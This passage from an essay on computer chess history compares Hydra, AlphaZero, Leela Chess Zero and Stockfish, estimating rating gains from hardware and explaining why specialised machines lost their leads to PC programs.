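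| October 2004 | Games against grandmasters, Bilbao | 3.5 out of 4 |
| June 2005 | Match with Michael Adams, London | Won 5.5–0.5 |
| June 2005 | Freestyle tournament, two entries | 3.5 and 4 out of 8 |
| April 2006 | Freestyle tournament | First, 5.5 out of 7 |
| June 2006 | Freestyle tournament | Tied for fifth to sixteenth |

The match with Shredder is the best measure of what the hardware gained. Hydra's 16 processors and 16 cards could examine about 90 million positions per second. Shredder examined almost 2 million on a four-processor server, according to ChessBase. With a branching factor of 3, searching 45 times as fast is worth about 3.5 plies. Even at 84 points per ply, the gain Heinz measured for the twelfth ply, that should have added about 290 rating points. But ChessBase's *Hydra unbeatable in Abu Dhabi* (2004) reported that Hydra won three games and drew five, a score that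 corresponds to a lead of 137 points.

Dividing the search among 16 processors probably explains some of the missing points, and Shredder may have made better use of each position. But the 95 percent range for eight such games is about 15 to 310 points, so chance could account for the whole difference.

The grandmaster John Nunn pointed out in ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005) that Fritz had matched Hydra's score of 3.5 out of 4 at Bilbao while running on a laptop from a local department store. Fritz's opponents were Ruslan Ponomariov, Veselin Topalov and Sergey Karjakin. Four games each are too few to show that the two machines were equally strong, but Fritz's result does show that a machine didn't need FPGA cards to beat very strong grandmasters.

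Hydra's most famous result was its June 2005 match against Adams, then the world's number seven. Running on 32 processors and cards, it won five games and drew one. Newborn (2011), in *Beyond Deep Blue*, thought this was perhaps the first major match in which a computer had beaten a top grandmaster so badly.

The score implies that Hydra played about 417 rating points better than Adams, but six games are too few to support so large a figure. Adjusting for the small number of games, Sonas estimated Hydra's performance rating at about 2850, compared with 2806 for Deep Blue in 1997 by the same method. Adams had also prepared less than Kasparov and Kramnik did for their matches. Kramnik had insisted on a copy of Fritz months in advance, but Adams could not get a copy of Hydra to practise against.

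The chess writer Mig Greengard noticed that Hydra had played nothing "out of reach of strong software", because it hadn't needed to. That same month, both entries from Hydra, the world's fastest chess machine, failed to qualify for the final stage of a freestyle tournament, in which players could use any program and any human help. People with laptops did better, though errors by Hydra's operators and in its program contributed to the failure.

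Greengard also predicted that the sponsor would have little incentive to pay for more speed when Hydra was already scoring well against top-ten players. PAL did expand the machine to 64 processors, and in that form it won the freestyle event of April 2006, but Hydra played its last games that June. In June 2009 Christopher Lutz, the team's grandmaster, said that the project had ended because the sponsors had decided to stop.

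Lorenz, Donninger and colleagues (2020) say in their retrospective that Hydra passed 3000 rating points in 2004, ahead of every other machine and every person. It was probably the strongest player in the world that year, though its exact rating is less certain. Most of its measured lead over PC programs had gone within about two years, if games on SSDF's hardware are a fair guide. Hydra had led Shredder 9's predecessor by 137 points, and in 2006 Rybka 1.2 was 81 points above Shredder 9 on the SSDF list.

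### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, came from research on machine learning and ran on hardware with no chess circuits. It used tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google had designed for the large matrix multiplications in neural networks. DeepMind's *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play* (2017) describes how the program, given only the rules of chess, started from random play and learned by playing against itself. For a given position, its network estimated the result of the game and assigned a probability to each move. The search then examined mainly the moves that looked most promising.

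DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the training games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. Chess training took nine hours and 44 million games. A single first-generation TPU would have needed about five years to play that many.

AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It ran on four TPUs and examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads and examined 70 million, nearly 900 times as many. The special hardware therefore let AlphaZero evaluate each position much better.

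Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to the match conditions. Both programs had exactly one minute for every move, so Stockfish could not use the code its developers had written to save time for critical positions. Its transposition table had only one gigabyte of memory, far too little for 64 threads. The version was also a year old.

DeepMind answered most of these objections in a longer match, which it published in *Science* in December 2018. Each program had three hours for the game plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish 8 had 44 processor cores and a 32-gigabyte table. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Its lead in rating points fell from

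400 × log₁₀(0.64 / 0.36) ≈ 100 to 400 × log₁₀(0.5745 / 0.4255) ≈ 52.

So the conditions of the first match may have inflated the result, although slower games also tend to produce more draws. AlphaZero was still the stronger player, and it also beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018. By the time the article appeared, the Stockfish team had released two newer versions. DeepMind never entered AlphaZero in a public tournament or released the program.

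### The reply on ordinary hardware

Other programmers could rebuild AlphaZero from its description. Gary Linscott, who had worked on Stockfish, announced Leela Chess Zero in January 2018, a few weeks after DeepMind's first AlphaZero paper. Volunteers ran the self-play games on their own graphics cards, which also multiply matrices quickly. In May 2019, 17 months after AlphaZero's first results, Leela beat Stockfish 53.5–46.5 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online event that gives each kind of program strong hardware. Leela ran on consumer graphics cards in that final.

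Stockfish's developers then found a way to use a neural network without a graphics card. Yu Nasu had designed a small network in 2018 for programs that play shogi, or Japanese chess, and Hisayori Noda adapted it to Stockfish. The developers added it to the main version in August 2020 and measured a gain of more than 80 rating points in their own tests.

The network is fast because most of its first layer stays the same from one position to the next. In the original version, every piece except the kings contributed 256 numbers to a running total for each side. With 30 such pieces on the board, computing one side's total from scratch takes 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions. A quiet move takes a piece off one square and puts it on another, so the program updates that total by subtracting one set of numbers and adding another, which takes only 512 operations. It recomputes a side's total from scratch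 only when that side moves its king. Ordinary processors can do many of these additions at once, so Stockfish kept its fast alpha-beta search and gained a better evaluation.

Leela and Stockfish had been trading the TCEC title, but Stockfish kept it after the change. In 2025 it was still winning on general-purpose processors, and Leela, running on graphics cards, usually came second. Stockfish's developers also trained later networks on positions from Leela's self-play games, so a laptop can now run a program with some of the knowledge that first required thousands of TPUs.

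### Why were the leads so short?

Flexible hardware didn't preserve the leads of Hydra and AlphaZero. Donninger could change Hydra's circuits between games, and its search already pruned like a PC program's, yet Rybka removed most of its lead within about two years. AlphaZero's chips were even less restrictive, since they could run any network that DeepMind trained. Inflexible hardware can shorten a lead, and fixed circuits are the obvious explanation for what happened to Deep Blue.

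Publication mattered most in AlphaZero's case. DeepMind kept its program and trained network private, but Leela's programmers worked directly from its published description of the method, and programmers later trained Stockfish on Leela's games. Donninger and Lorenz also published Hydra's design, but there is no sign that Rybka's programmer needed it. The published ideas that helped PC programs catch up with Hydra came from another PC program, Fruit.

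All three sponsors stopped soon after a famous success. IBM retired Deep Blue after it beat Kasparov, PAL ended Hydra's public games a year after it beat Adams, and DeepMind moved on to other problems. Their decisions gave PC programmers a fixed target. But more money might not have kept Hydra ahead for long. With a branching factor of 3, doubling the number of cards adds at most 0.63 plies, or about 53 points at Heinz's lowest rate. Donninger and Lorenz estimated that PC programs were gaining about 30 points a year, and Grace's long-run figure was 50. PAL would have had to double Hydra's speed every one to two years to keep its lead, and Rybka's arrival would have cut that lead by more than a year's progress at once.

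The small market for chess hardware is the explanation that fits the most cases. Hsu needed backers to pay for a new chip that only chess players would buy, while PC programmers got faster processors for free whenever their customers replaced their computers. ChessBase had hoped to sell Brutus but gave up the project to PAL. Companies paid to develop TPUs and graphics cards for other uses. Leela's volunteers already owned the cards they needed, and many had bought them to play video games.
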